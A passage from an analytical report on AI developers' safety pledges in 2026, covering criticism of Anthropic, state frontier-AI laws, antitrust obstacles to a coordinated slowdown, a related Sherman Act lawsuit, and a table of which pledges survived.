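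In November, more critics challenged Anthropic's reputation for caution by signing a statement that called the developer "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the statement and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment.

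Anthropic's main argument against such criticism, given in its February policy, is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The argument has some merit, but it could justify almost any pace, because a company can nearly always name a less careful rival. It would be more convincing if Anthropic stated publicly which rivals it meant, how far behind they were, and what evidence would persuade it to slow down.

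### What the state laws require

State laws make some safety practices compulsory. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describe these main duties for large frontier developers:

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
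| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, though bad publicity or further violations would cost more.

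None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI. Incident reports reveal failures after they happen, but the parties to a pacing agreement would need to detect a secret advance in capability. The Illinois audits could provide a stronger check, but they start in 2028. If an 18-month final stretch like the one in Gan's scenario had begun in late 2026, it would be well under way by then.

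Williams and Freund say that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for European rules. But the laws don't turn every voluntary promise into a legal duty, so a company can withdraw an ambitious promise and still comply. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) did the same in May 2026 for the California and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its wider safety work.

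Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that governments should do more. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state transparency laws but says that transparency is no longer enough. OpenAI calls for democratic processes, rather than any one company, to decide the pace of AI. The companies risk little by saying this while a federal speed limit remains unlikely, but their statements are still useful because they make it harder for the companies to oppose a common rule later.

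### The antitrust obstacle

Without such a rule, companies would have to agree on a pace among themselves, which may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement of this kind, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products.

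The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. The risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and greatest if they make a formal agreement. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when to pause. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

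According to the theory of commitments, a conditional pledge needs clear terms, a way to verify compliance and a response to cheating, but the same features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Arguing that the agreement promotes safety might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years litigating the question.

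On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also cited an OpenAI executive's statement that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged possible harm to paying subscribers. They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake.

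The case does not establish that an illegal agreement exists, or even that the companies slowed down. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that they did. Still, the lawsuit shows the risk of promising publicly to slow down under specific conditions. Such a promise reassures rivals, but also gives plaintiffs evidence to use against the company.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their market position. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause that preserves the current ranking helps the leaders. But a selfish motive would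 not make the danger less real, so the terms of an exemption matter more than why the companies want it.

One narrower solution, which Lawfare suggests, is for regulators to issue guidance that good-faith safety research will not face automatic condemnation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate over whether existing law was already sufficient or companies needed clearer guidance. Felstead considers a law that requires developers to stop at defined danger thresholds the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term.

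Antitrust law only partly explains the developers' lack of restraint. It does not prevent a company from slowing down alone, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before working on safety. The law mainly blocks agreements that would make slowing down less damaging to each company, so each must weigh the loss of customers, investors and influence by itself.

### Which pledges lasted

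By December 2026, the main promises had fared as follows:

| Pledge | Outcome | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause if safeguards fell short (2023) | Weakened in 2024, withdrawn in 2026 | A stated cause of the withdrawal, along with politics, unclear tests and safeguards that one company could not achieve |
| Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse (2025) | Kept, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard | Not a stated cause of the narrowing; Anthropic cited its view of the threat |
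| OpenAI's safeguards before release (2025) | Still the basis of its policy in May 2026 | Built in, because careless rivals can justify weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic's competitor promises (2026) | Kept in the July revision | Built in, because most of them depend on what rivals do |
| Embedded evaluators (2026) | In place at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed agreements | Plausibly helpful, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer |
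| White House accord (2026) | Too recent to judge | A plausible reason for setting no speed limit |

The promises that lasted were either less burdensome than a pause or allowed an exception when rivals behaved badly. Anthropic said it could implement its chemical and biological safeguards at a reasonable cost. It withdrew its promise to pause, which could have made it lose its place among the leaders. We would expect this pattern if competition leads developers to weaken or drop burdensome unilateral promises.

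Six promises are too few to confirm the pattern, and they differ in more than how burdensome they are to keep. The promise to pause was also the oldest and vaguest, and it may have required safeguards that nobody knew how to build. Several of the surviving promises are less than a year old. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead, for example, will not be seriously tested unless the company has a large lead and cannot show that its next model is safe.
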